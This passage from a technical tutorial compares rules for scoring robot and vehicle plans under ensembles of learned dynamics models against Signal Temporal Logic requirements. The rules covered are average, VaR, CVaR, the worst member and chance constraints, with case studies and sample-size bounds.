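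Averaging the trajectories before scoring them hides the problem in plan A completely. If all members reach their peak at the last step, the averaged trajectory peaks at 5.26 metres and scores 0.74, even higher than the average robustness.

### What each rule assumes about the real system

CVaR can also be defined as a worst-case average, which makes the assumptions easier to compare. Akella and colleagues explain that CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it is equivalent to a worst-case expected value over a set of probability distributions. VaR is not coherent. For an ensemble of M models, CVaR is the lowest weighted average of the scores over all nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and are each at most 1/(αM).

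With five members and α = 0.4, no weight can exceed 0.5, so the planner guards against any one member having up to a 50% probability of being right, instead of the 20% that equal weights imply. Setting α = 1 forces all the weights to be equal, which gives the average score, while α = 0.2 allows one member to have all the weight, which gives the worst score. An engineer who is less confident that all members are equally probable would therefore choose a smaller tail share.

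Averaging also lets a large margin under one member offset a violation under another, which is strange for a requirement that the system either meets or fails. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) points out that average performance can be close to its maximum even when performance drops sharply for some models.

A case study by Akella and colleagues shows that an average can mislead. Two neural networks each steered a simulated car through a left turn 1,000 times, with random starting positions and noisy controls. The formula required the car to stay within its lane at all times. The first network satisfied it on 97.5% of runs and the second on 86.3%, but the second had the better average robustness, probably because it followed the lane closely on most runs and strayed far from it on a few. Both VaR and CVaR ranked the first network higher. The scores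 in this study varied because of noise and starting positions, not because of different models, but the average, VaR and CVaR are calculated the same way from the scores of an ensemble's members.

An average over members also differs from an average over runs. If member 5 describes the real cart, plan A overruns the limit on every run, however well it does under the other four members. The average suits a team that sends one plan to many different carts and cares about their mean margin. It is also adequate when every member predicts a comfortable margin and the planner only has to choose among safe plans.

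Liu, Nishioka and Belta (2021), in *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the average rule with STL. They train a control policy to maximise mean robustness over 200 rollouts, using a differentiable variant of the score. Each rollout has its own starting state and dropout mask, and the method scores each trajectory before averaging. They average over models to reduce the bias that arises when a planner relies fully on a single model, even where it is wrong. The average does not give extra weight to low scores. Because the starting state and the mask change together, a low score may reflect a difficult start or a pessimistic model.

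Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, compared tail shares directly. They trained policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot on many versions of the simulator, which differed in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia. At each iteration they ran the policy on 240 versions and updated it using only the worst share of the runs. They then tested each policy on a grid of physical parameters. The scores are sums of rewards, where higher is better:

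| Training objective | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs (average) | 3224 | 1354 | 1198 |
| Worst 20% | 3097 | 1833 | 1527 |
| Worst 10% | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |
| Worst 5% | 2889 | 2633 | 1662 |

Using many models instead of one made the biggest difference to the mean. Training on the worst 10% of runs then lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5% barely improved the 5th percentile further and lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile. Learning also became unstable when training used only a small tail from the start, so the first 100 of the 200 iterations used all the runs. This experiment did not involve STL or learned dynamics, but it suggests that training on a moderate tail can give most of the protection against poor runs while lowering average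 performance only slightly.

Some planners instead subtract a penalty for spread from the average. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which deals with ensembles of learned reward functions, includes such a rule, the mean minus λ times the variance. However, scores above the mean also add to the variance, so a plan can be penalised because one member predicted a larger margin. With λ = 3, plan B scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.044 = 0.368. If member 5 gave it 0.4 instead of 0.9, the mean would fall to 0.4 and the variance to 0.004, so the penalised score would rise to 0.388. Under the four rules above, lowering one member's score can never raise the combined score.

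### The case for the worst member

The worst-member rule has the advantage of needing no probabilities. The members of a neural ensemble come from different starting weights and resampled data, so the share of members predicting a violation is not guaranteed to match the probability of a violation.

If the worst score any member gives a plan is positive, the plan's real score is positive too, provided at least one member does not overestimate it. That member can be inaccurate, as long as it does not overestimate that plan's score, and it can be a different member for each plan. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* makes the same argument about rewards, and adds that the mean gives no such protection, since an optimiser can exploit a single member that overestimates.

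One objection to the worst-member rule is that a single bad member can determine which plan is chosen. Suppose a badly trained sixth member underestimates every push. It predicts that the cart will peak at 3.5 metres under plan A and 3.0 metres under plan B, which gives scores of −0.5 and −1.0. The worst-member rule now ranks A above B, so the planner chooses the plan that member 5 predicts will overrun. The mean of the two worst scores still ranks B higher, at −0.35 against −0.40 for A, because it also includes member 5's low score for A.

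A pessimistic member can also make every plan look unacceptable. Akella and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that plans for the worst case and finds no feasible path through the rubble. The remedy is to test each member on held-out rollouts before using its scores, and to retrain or drop the ones that fail. An engineer should set this test in advance and base it on prediction error, because dropping members for giving low scores would remove the protection the ensemble is meant to provide.

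The worst-member score also depends on the size of the ensemble. If the members' scores for a plan follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. A planner that uses the worst score is therefore much more cautious with 100 members than with five, even if the members are equally good. CVaR at a fixed tail share converges as members are added, so it is the better choice for large ensembles and for methods such as Gaussian processes that can generate any number of samples.

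A more serious objection is that the real system may score lower than every member. Suppose, generously, that the real cart is like one more draw from the process that produced the five members. For a plan fixed in advance, each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the real cart scores lower than all five members one time in six. With 20 members, this happens one time in 21.

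Searching for a good plan makes this worse. If each of the five members independently overestimated half of all plans, all five would overestimate about 3% of them. The planner picks the plan with the highest worst-member score, so it is more likely than a random choice to land on one of these. Members trained on similar data may also share errors, as discussed in a later section.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested a case of this kind in simulation, using robots that differed from every model in the ensemble. They gave all the training models the same torso mass, varied the other parameters, and then tried the policy on robots with different torso masses. The policy worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the training models also varied in mass. Robustness to the differences within an ensemble can therefore give some protection against differences that the ensemble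 doesn't include.

The worst-member rule is a sensible default for an ensemble of about five members when violating the requirement would do damage, as long as every member has passed the held-out test. Computing the mean of the two worst scores is also useful. If the two rules choose different plans, the choice depends on one member, whose predictions are worth checking.

### Planning with only the noisiest member

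Some planners avoid rolling out every member for every candidate. In *Learning Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Model for Autonomous Off-Road Rally Driving*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) use an ensemble of five probabilistic networks to predict the motion of a simulated off-road vehicle. At each step of a rollout, their planner uses only the mean prediction of the member with the largest predicted standard deviation. They describe this as considering the worst case among the members.

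The member that predicts the most noise may not have the worst score for the formula. In plan A, member 1 might predict a peak of 5.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, while member 5 predicts a peak of 6.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The shortcut would use member 1's score of 1.0, although the worst-member score is −0.3. The predicted standard deviation measures the expected scatter around a member's own prediction, but not which way that prediction errs or where the limit is. It is also unreliable for inputs unlike the training data, where a warning is most needed.

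The shortcut can also change member at every step, so errors can cancel as they do when a rollout redraws its member.

With the full set of cost terms, the vehicle completed ten laps without a failure. Without the term that penalises uncertainty, it failed three times. That term includes the members' disagreement, so the planner took all five members into account through the cost. The experiments varied the cost terms and the model but did not compare the shortcut with rolling out every member, so they do not show how much the shortcut contributed.

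With the worst-member rule, a planner that only needs the best plan can save computation without changing which plan it selects. It can score each candidate under one member at a time and drop the candidate as soon as a score falls below the best worst-member score found so far, since further members cannot raise the candidate's minimum.

### The order of operations

A planner can combine the members at the formula level or the predicate level. At the formula level, it computes each member's robustness for the whole formula and takes the lowest. At the predicate level, it takes the lowest margin over the members for each predicate at each time, then applies the formula to those margins.

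For "always" and "and", the two levels give the same result. Both operators take a minimum, and the order of two minimums does not matter:

min over m of (min over t of μ(s_m(t))) = min over t of (min over m of μ(s_m(t))).

"Eventually" and "or" take a maximum, which does not commute with a minimum. For example, a robot may have to visit a zone at one of two times, and two ensemble members may disagree about when it will get there.

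| | First time | Second time | Best over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Member 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Lower of the two margins | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both members predict a visit, so the formula-level score is +0.5. The predicate-level score is −0.5, because the members never place the robot in the zone at the same time. Combining at the predicate level effectively changes the requirement from "under every member, the robot visits the zone at some time" to "at some time, the robot is in the zone under every member".

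If the formula contains no negation, the predicate-level score is never higher than the formula-level score. Each member's margins are at least as large as the lowest margins across all members, and raising a margin cannot lower the robustness of such a formula. Combining worst cases at the predicate level is therefore safe, but it can reject good plans.

It also makes the score depend on how the engineer writes the formula. For example, two members might predict that the vehicle will pass an obstacle in the middle of the road at y = +1 and y = −1 respectively. With the single predicate |y| ≥ 0.5, the formula-level and predicate-level scores are both +0.5. With the equivalent formula (y ≥ 0.5) ∨ (y ≤ −0.5), the formula-level score is still +0.5, but the predicate-level score is −1.5 because the lowest margin for each predicate is −1.5.

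Negation causes a more dangerous error. If the cart's limit is written as ¬(x > 6), the margin of the inner predicate is x − 6. Its lowest value at the peak of plan A is −1.1, from member 3, which predicts the shortest run. Negation turns this into +1.1, so the combined score no longer shows the overrun. Combining at the predicate level therefore requires first rewriting the formula so that no negations remain outside the predicates.

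With VaR, combining at the predicate level can err on the unsafe side even for "always". Suppose a vehicle must stay in its corridor for five seconds, and five members each predict that it will leave briefly, all at different seconds. At each second, four members predict that the vehicle is inside, and VaR at α = 0.2 disregards the fifth. The combined margin is therefore positive at every second, and the plan passes. Combining at the formula level rejects the plan, because every member's trajectory violates the formula and so all five scores are negative.

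In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built a planner that combines members before the formula level. They train an ensemble of neural dynamics models and a classifier that labels each predicted state as safe (0) or unsafe (1). The planner averages the reward over the members. For safety, it takes the highest label over the members at each time step and sums these labels. The sum is zero exactly when every member predicts a safe state at every step, so for an "always safe" requirement this method accepts the same plans as the formula-level rule.

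The combined cost can still differ from the costs of the individual rollouts. If two members each predict one unsafe step at different times, the combined cost is 2 before discounting, although neither rollout has a cost above 1. This affects the ranking when no candidate is safe, because the planner then keeps the candidates with the lowest cost. The same method would not work for the "eventually" operator.

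Separating reward from safety is useful on its own. An STL planner could require the safety part of a formula to hold under every member and maximise the average robustness of the rest. For the cart, it would reject plan A because member 5 predicts that the cart will break the 6-metre limit, but it would not reject a plan just because one member predicts that the cart will not reach 4 metres. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested the separation with rewards and learned safety labels, so using it with STL robustness extends their method.

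### Measuring the risk of the whole formula

Research on STL under uncertainty has the same two levels. Risk signal temporal logic applies a risk measure to each predicate and leaves the other operators as they are. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026), a recent example, describes the uncertain state by a Gaussian distribution, which turns each risk predicate into an ordinary function of the distribution's parameters. This is convenient for optimisation, but it measures risk at each time separately.

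Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, measure the risk of the whole formula. Let X be a random trajectory, and let dist(X) be its distance from the set of trajectories that violate the formula φ. The distance is zero if X already violates φ. The STL robustness risk is

R(−dist(X)),

where R is a risk measure such as VaR or CVaR in its usual form for costs. The minus sign makes a large margin a low cost. They chose this distance over a signed one because, for a trajectory that violates φ, the signed distance measures how robustly it satisfies ¬φ, which is not the risk they want to measure.

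The distance is usually too hard to compute, so they replace it with the robustness ρ and use R(−ρ(φ, X, 0)). Since ρ is never greater than the distance, −ρ is never a smaller cost than −dist(X). If R is monotone, meaning that raising the cost of some outcomes can never lower the risk, it follows that

R(−dist(X)) ≤ R(−ρ(φ, X, 0)).

The computable risk is therefore an upper bound on the real risk. This bound applies to the average, VaR and CVaR because they are monotone, but not to the mean with a variance penalty, which is not monotone. If X is equally likely to be any of the M rollouts, −R(−ρ) equals the average, VaR or CVaR of the members' scores as defined above.

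In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, a capacitor charged to 5 volts must stay at or below 1 volt from 2 seconds onwards, but the circuit's resistance is unknown. Each simulated run draws one resistance and keeps it throughout, just as each rollout in an ensemble keeps one member. From 100,000 runs, they find that the margin is at least 0.38 volts with a probability of about 90%.

The distribution of ρ is rarely known, so both papers estimate the risk from samples. To bound VaR from N independent trajectories, they sort the costs and read off the value at the level

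1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

instead of at 1 − α. If the distribution of costs is continuous, the result is an upper bound on VaR with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Lindemann, Matni and Pappas used this method to compare six routes for a hospital robot that makes two deliveries while avoiding two areas where people work. The positions of those areas were uncertain. With 6,500 samples and δ = 0.001, they obtained these results, with the sign changed so that positive numbers are margins:

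| Route | Score if the areas are where expected | Margin with 90% probability | Margin with 97.5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.336 | −0.539 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.162 | −0.336 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Four of the routes have the same score when the areas are where the robot expects them. Route 3 scores lower than the other three at 90%, but the scores of routes 4, 5 and 6 differ only at 97.5%. That comparison depends on very few samples because the correction adds 0.024 to the level, so the bound at 97.5% is read off at 99.92%, about the sixth-worst of the 6,500 trajectories.

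Five ensemble members are far too few for this method. With N = 5 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.61, so for any tail share below 61% the level exceeds 1 and the bound is infinite. A finite bound for the worst 10% requires at least 185 independent samples.

The CVaR bound in Lindemann and colleagues needs even more samples. It adds √(5 ln(3/δ) / (Nα)) times the full range of possible scores to the estimate from N samples. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, keeping the added term to a tenth of the range takes about 20,000 samples.

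Counting successes needs fewer samples. Akella and colleagues report a four-legged robot that stayed safe in all 50 randomised trials. If its probability of success were 90% or less, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be at most 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so they conclude with about 99.5% confidence that the probability is at least 90%. For a plan that succeeds under all five members, the same calculation gives only 41% confidence that its probability of success is at least 90%. The calculation is also valid only if the members are independent draws from a distribution that describes the real system, which training on resampled data does not ensure.

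## Setting a permitted probability of failure

An engineer may care more about limiting risk than about getting the best possible score. If the cart may fail on at most 5% of runs, the planner can choose the plan within that limit that uses the least energy. Such a limit is a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Checking a chance constraint requires a probability distribution over trajectories, which most controllers of this kind get from a noise model or a Gaussian process. A small ensemble can also provide probabilities, but only as rough estimates.

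### One limit for the formula or one for each predicate

Let X be a random trajectory and φ a formula. A chance constraint on the whole formula is

P(X satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. This is usually what the engineer wants, but it is hard to compute because it depends on the states at many times jointly. Limiting the risk of each predicate separately is easier. Sadigh and Kapoor introduced a language for this, probabilistic STL, in 2016. It keeps the operators of STL, but a predicate μ(s) ≥ 0 counts as true at time t only if

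P(μ(X_t) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

The operators then combine these truth values as usual, so the result depends on the distribution of trajectories, not on which trajectory occurs.

Dai (2025), in the thesis *Model Predictive Control for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, points out that a predicate and its negation can both be false in this language. If the cart has a 50% chance of being beyond 6 metres, neither "within 6 metres" nor "beyond 6 metres" holds with 95% probability. The grammar therefore allows negation only directly in front of a predicate, where it means that the opposite inequality is probable enough.

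Bounding each predicate's probability of failure by ε does not bound the formula's probability of failure by ε. The bound is too weak for "always". If the cart stays within its limit with 95% probability at each of 40 moments, and these events are independent, the probability that it stays within the limit throughout is only 13%. The bound can also be too strict for "eventually", as when the robot in the earlier example is certain to visit the zone but equally likely to do so at either time. The probability that it is in the zone then never exceeds 50% at either time.

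### Turning a probability into a margin

When the predicted state is normally distributed and the predicate is affine, a chance constraint becomes an ordinary inequality. Write the predicate as aᵀx + b ≥ 0, and let the state x have mean m and covariance Σ. Then aᵀx + b is also normal, with mean aᵀm + b and standard deviation σ = √(aᵀΣa). Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ gives a standard normal variable v, and the predicate fails when

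v < −(aᵀm + b)/σ.

The probability of this is Φ(−(aᵀm + b)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Requiring it to be at most ε, and applying the inverse of Φ to both sides, gives

aᵀm + b ≥ zσ, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

The planner can therefore check the predicate on the mean prediction alone, as long as it requires a margin of z standard deviations. For ε = 5%, z is 1.64. If the cart's predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the mean must stay below 5.51 metres to satisfy the 6-metre limit at this probability.

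Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020), in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend this idea to other measures of risk. For linear systems with affine predicates, they show that risk signal temporal logic, described earlier, reduces to an ordinary STL formula on the mean trajectory, with each predicate tightened by a computable margin. Existing STL planners can then handle it. They work out the case in which the planner knows the mean and variance of the disturbances but not the shape of their distribution. Guarding against every distribution with that mean and variance requires

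z = √((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 4.36 for ε = 5%.

In a simulated test of the method, two agents had to stay close together and avoid an obstacle while one of them reached a goal. The permitted risk was 10% for each obstacle predicate and 50% for each goal predicate. With a planner that ignored the disturbances, the agent reached the goal in 16 of 100 runs, and there were sometimes collisions with the obstacle. With tightened predicates, it reached the goal in 98 of 100 runs. The margins stopped growing after one second to limit the effect of increasing uncertainty, so the later constraints were looser than the stated risks require.

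*Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the same multiplier for linear systems in continuous time. It adds a second margin, the time step multiplied by a bound on how fast the mean and covariance can change, so that the constraints also hold between samples.

### Dividing the failure budget

Boole's inequality states that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore, if a formula holds whenever n predicates hold at given times, and each predicate fails with probability at most δ/n, the formula fails with probability at most δ, regardless of how the failures depend on one another.

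Suppose a model of the cart takes ten steps a second. The 6-metre limit then applies to 40 predicted positions, and dividing a 5% failure budget equally among them allows 0.125% for each. The multiplier z rises from 1.64 to 3.02, which increases the margin from 0.49 to 0.91 metres when the standard deviation is 0.3 metres. Reaching the 4-metre mark adds one more predicate, because the cart has to be past the mark at only one chosen moment. That predicate needs the same margin, so the mean position at that moment must lie between about 4.91 and 5.09 metres. If the standard deviation were above 0.33 metres, no plan could satisfy both margins.

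The multiplier grows slowly with the number of predicates if the distribution is normal and quickly if its shape is unknown:

| Permitted failure per predicate | z for a normal distribution | z for any distribution with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.125% | 3.02 | 28.3 |

With the last of these values, the cart would need a margin of 8.5 metres.

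Boole's inequality is more conservative when the failures overlap more. If the 40 events were independent and each had its full permitted probability of 0.125%, the plan would fail with a probability of 4.9%, almost exactly the 5% that the engineer permitted. But positions a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same. If the main uncertainty is the strength of the motor, a cart that is beyond the limit after 3.9 seconds will usually be beyond it after 4 seconds too. In the extreme case, where the last event includes all the others, the plan fails with a probability of only 0.125%, a fortieth of what was permitted. Failures caused by the persistent errors that an ensemble represents are close to this extreme.

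An equal split is also wasteful because the cart is metres from the limit for most of the run and needs almost none of the budget there. The shares only have to add up to the budget, so a planner can choose them as part of the optimisation and assign most of the budget to the last few positions.

### Keeping the limit while replanning

*Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues, 2017) considers linear systems with random disturbances. It places the chance constraint on the whole formula and keeps it there as the controller replans. The end time stays fixed, so each new plan is one step shorter than the last, and the states already observed still count towards the formula. The method divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, equally among the N planning problems, then uses Boole's inequality to divide each share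 over the operators and time steps until only single predicates remain. If every planning problem has a solution, the controlled system satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a cart that replans at all 40 steps, the double division would leave 0.003% for each position in the first plan and raise the margin to 4.0 standard deviations. The theorem also requires every problem to have a solution. Normally distributed disturbances have no upper bound, so one can always push the system into a state from which no plan meets the constraint. Farahani and colleagues suggest repeating the previous action in that case and trying again at the next step, but their theorem does not cover such runs.

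In one test, the controller had to keep a simulated room above a reference temperature whenever someone was in it. It planned over 12 hours in half-hour steps, with a permitted probability of failure of δ = 10%. None of 200 simulated runs violated the requirement, although the limit would have allowed about 20 to do so, partly because of the conservative split and partly because the objective rewarded robustness as well as low airflow. Average fan energy was 2.5 kWh, compared with 12.2 kWh for a controller that planned for the worst disturbance in a bounded set. Permitting a small probability of failure can therefore save a lot of energy even when failures are much rarer than the limit allows.

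### One tube for the whole trajectory

Ma, Liu and colleagues avoid dividing the budget in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). They first plan a noise-free trajectory, then use a feedback controller to keep the real system near it. They choose the feedback so that neighbouring trajectories converge, which lets them compute a tube around the plan that contains the real trajectory for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. The planner shrinks goal regions and enlarges obstacles by the tube's radius. If the noise-free trajectory satisfies the resulting stricter formula, the real one satisfies the original formula with probability at least 1 − δ.

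Staying in the tube is a single event that covers every predicate at every time, including between samples, so there are no separate failure probabilities to add up. In a comparison on a linear system, the margins of two discrete-time methods grew with the number of time steps, while the tube's radius did not change. The radius also grew less than those margins when the permitted probability of failure was lowered.

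Ma and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations on each of four systems with δ = 0.1%. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula:

| Planner | Double integrator | Car | Planar aircraft | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same feedback, no tightening | 0.2% | 2.6% | 34.6% | 50.0% |
| Shrinking-horizon replanning, no chance constraint | 21.8% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 77.6% |
| Tube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

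Replanning alone did badly because each new plan could pass along the edge of an obstacle. This baseline had no chance constraint, so the table shows that a margin matters but not that the tube is better than Boole's inequality. A real four-legged robot also completed its task in all 50 trials.

The method assumes known dynamics and a known bound on the strength of the noise, so the tube does not account for a persistent model error, such as overestimating how well the brakes work.

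### A chance-constrained controller with a learned model

Dai, Pant and Smith (2024), in *Model Predictive Control for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, the article that became the core of Dai's thesis, apply probabilistic STL to a model learned partly from data. They write the system as

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + B( g(x_k, u_k) + w_k ),

where f is a known but simplified model, g is the unknown remainder, w is noise and B is a known matrix that determines which state variables the remainder affects. Subtracting the prediction of f from each recorded next state leaves samples of g plus noise, and a Gaussian process learns g from these.

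The controller predicts a mean and a covariance for each future state. It treats the state, the action and the remainder as jointly normal at every step, and linearises f around the mean to carry the covariance forward. Each predicate then becomes a tightened inequality on the mean, as derived above. A binary variable for each predicate and time is 1 if the planner relies on that inequality. "And" requires all of its variables to be 1, while "or" requires at least one. The controller minimises expected control cost over the plans that satisfy the formula. Because the dynamics are nonlinear and some variables are binary, this is a mixed-integer nonlinear program.

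The first case study is a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. For six minutes, the formula allows the reactor's composition to fall below a threshold only while its temperature is also below a threshold. The simulated reactor includes a disturbance that is missing from f and grows exponentially with the amount of cooling. The Gaussian process had only 18 training points. In the second case study, a car changes lanes to avoid an obstacle and returns to its lane within four seconds. The simplified model ignores tyre slip, while the simulator includes it and varies the friction across the road. The Gaussian process had 127 training points in this case. To plan fast enough, the controller linearised the learned dynamics around its previous plan and calculated the covariances in advance.

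Two comparison controllers used only f. One minimised control cost subject to the STL formula, and the other maximised a smooth approximation of robustness. An "oracle" also maximised smooth robustness but knew the full simulated dynamics apart from the noise. Every controller made 900 runs per task, 30 from each of 30 starting states:

| Controller | Reactor success | Reactor control cost | Reactor solver time (s) | Lane-change success | Lane-change control cost | Lane-change solver time (s) |
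|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, lowest cost | 16% | <0.1 | 0.6 | 0% | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| Simplified model, highest robustness | 43% | 12.0 | <0.1 | 84% | 683.6 | 0.17 |
| Learned model, ε = 1% | 63% | 0.2 | 11.8 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Learned model, ε = 10% | 78% | 0.3 | 9.5 | 81% | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Learned model, ε = 20% | 87% | 0.4 | 7.9 | 76% | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Learned model, ε = 30% | 77% | 0.4 | 7.5 | 71% | 1.0 | 0.07 |
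| Oracle | 87% | 7.6 | <0.1 | 100% | 713.0 | 0.24 |

In the reactor, the controller with the learned model succeeded more often than both comparison controllers at every setting. It also used at most a thirtieth of the control effort of robustness maximisation, which kept the cooling at its limit even after the temperature no longer needed to be low. In the lane change, only the strictest setting beat robustness maximisation with the simplified model.

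The study does not separate the effect of the learned model from that of the chance constraint, because no controller maximised robustness on the learned model. The oracle maximised robustness in the same way as the second comparison controller but used the true dynamics, which raised the success rate from 43% to 87% in the reactor and from 84% to 100% in the lane change. A better model may therefore explain much of the gain.

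A smaller test in the thesis gave the opposite ranking. The task was to control two reactors together under a formula that compared their states. Maximising robustness on the simplified model succeeded in all ten runs, while the centralised controller with the learned model succeeded in four. All ten runs began from the same state, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that the learned controller does not always perform better.

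### Why a stricter limit can cause more failures

The reactor's success rate rose from 63% to 87% as the permitted failure rate per predicate, ε, increased from 1% to 20%, then fell to 77% at 30%. Dai explains that stricter constraints help up to a point, after which the planning problem more often has no solution. At ε = 1% the margin is 2.33 standard deviations, which no plan can provide from some states. At 30% the margin is only 0.52 standard deviations, so a solution is easier to find, but disturbances are more likely to push the reactor past a threshold. In the lane change, success fell steadily from 90% to 71% as the limit was relaxed, which suggests that the car had enough room for the strictest margin.

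The permitted failure rate ε is a poor guide to the actual one, and in practice it was a setting to tune by simulation. If the model were correct, a single reactor plan with ε = 1% at each of its 12 predicted steps would satisfy the formula with a probability of at least 88%, by Boole's inequality, but the controller achieved only 63%. For ε = 20%, Boole's inequality gives no guarantee, since 12 × 20% is more than 100%, yet the controller achieved 87%.

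Stricter limits also made the reactor problem slower to solve. The controller had 30 seconds between actions and needed less than 12 on average, but at every setting the slowest 5% of solves took more than 30 seconds. At ε = 1% they took more than 94 seconds. In the lane change, the average solve time was well within the 0.125 seconds available, although some early solves took longer. In Dai's thesis, a different encoding of the same formula cut the average from about 0.06 to 0.01 seconds, with the same success rates.

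Dai and colleagues claim no guarantee for the controlled system. Earlier controllers based on probabilistic STL had such a guarantee because their designers knew the distribution of the disturbances. Here the distribution comes from a learned model and may be wrong, so they report how often simulated runs satisfied the ordinary STL formula. The approximations can add error, because the true distribution may not be normal and linearisation is less accurate for strongly nonlinear dynamics. The covariance update also treats the Gaussian process's errors at successive steps as separate random errors. If the Gaussian process underestimates the disturbance throughout the run, the error accumulates faster than the update predicts, as in the earlier example from Hewing and colleagues.

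### What counting members can support

A planner can apply the same tightening to an ensemble by using the mean and standard deviation of the members' predictions. With five members, however, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the members' predictions and the real position were all independent draws from one normal distribution, the correct multiplier, from Student's t distribution, would be 2.3 instead of 1.64 for a 5% risk and 7.4 instead of 3.02 for a 0.125% risk. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres among the members, the margin for a 0.125% risk would be 2.2 metres, which is more than the distance between the cart's two thresholds.

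Counting successes, as Akella and colleagues did with their four-legged robot, requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The same calculation can give a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction at a chosen confidence level. If a plan fixed in advance satisfies the formula under all n independently drawn models, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n).

| Draws, all satisfying the formula | 95% lower bound on the probability of satisfaction |
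|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Five successes out of five therefore support little more than the claim that success is more likely than failure. If one of the five fails, the bound drops to 34%. Reaching a 95% bound with one failure takes 93 draws. The robot's 50 successful runs in Ma and colleagues support a bound of 94%. Farahani and colleagues use a slightly more cautious, two-sided version of the bound to conclude from 200 runs that their planning problem has a solution with a probability of at least 98%.

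The plan must be fixed before the models are drawn, and a planner that searches for a plan with five successes violates this condition. If each of 1,000 candidate pushes satisfies the formula under only half of all possible models, each has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding under all five drawn models. About 31 would succeed on average, and the planner would probably find one. The bound of 55% would then be wrong, and the error would be larger for worse candidates.

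Testing the chosen plan on fresh draws solves this. A Gaussian process can supply them with little computation, but with a neural ensemble the team has to train 59 more networks. If the 1,000 candidates were listed before any model was drawn, the team can use Boole's inequality instead. Allowing each candidate a thousandth of the 5% chance of error raises the number of draws from 59 to 194, and the bound then holds for whichever candidate passes. Neither method certifies a controller that replans, since every new plan is a new choice. To assess such a controller, the team would have to run the whole replanning loop against each drawn model.

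### Why scenario bounds do not carry over

For some problems, the same draws can be used to choose a plan and to bound its risk. In a scenario program, the planner draws n models and finds the best decision that satisfies the constraints under all of them. If the problem is convex in its d decision variables, the probability that the chosen decision fails under more than a share ε of all models is at most

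Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. Maximising the cart's worst-case robustness over four pushes involves five variables, the pushes and the robustness itself. With ε = 5%, the bound falls below 5% at 181 draws.

The result relies on convexity because in a convex problem at most d of the draws determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. A planning problem is convex if every model is linear and the formula joins affine predicates with only "and" and "always". Most STL problems are not convex. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two plans hits it. Neural dynamics can destroy convexity even when the formula contains only "always". Without convexity, the number of draws that determine the solution has no limit known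 in advance. In versions of the theory for non-convex problems, the bound depends on how many such draws are counted after solving, and it is weak if there are many.

With linear models, an engineer can make the problem convex again by choosing in advance which side of an obstacle to pass on and when to arrive. These choices may exclude the best plan, but the bound on the probability of failure still holds for the resulting plan.

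### The models' probability and the real system's

These counts refer to the distribution that produced the models. For a given log of forty runs, networks trained with independent starting weights and bootstrap samples are independent draws from the training procedure. If a fixed plan satisfies the formula under 59 of 59 such networks, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the plan would satisfy the formula under at least 95% of all networks trained the same way.

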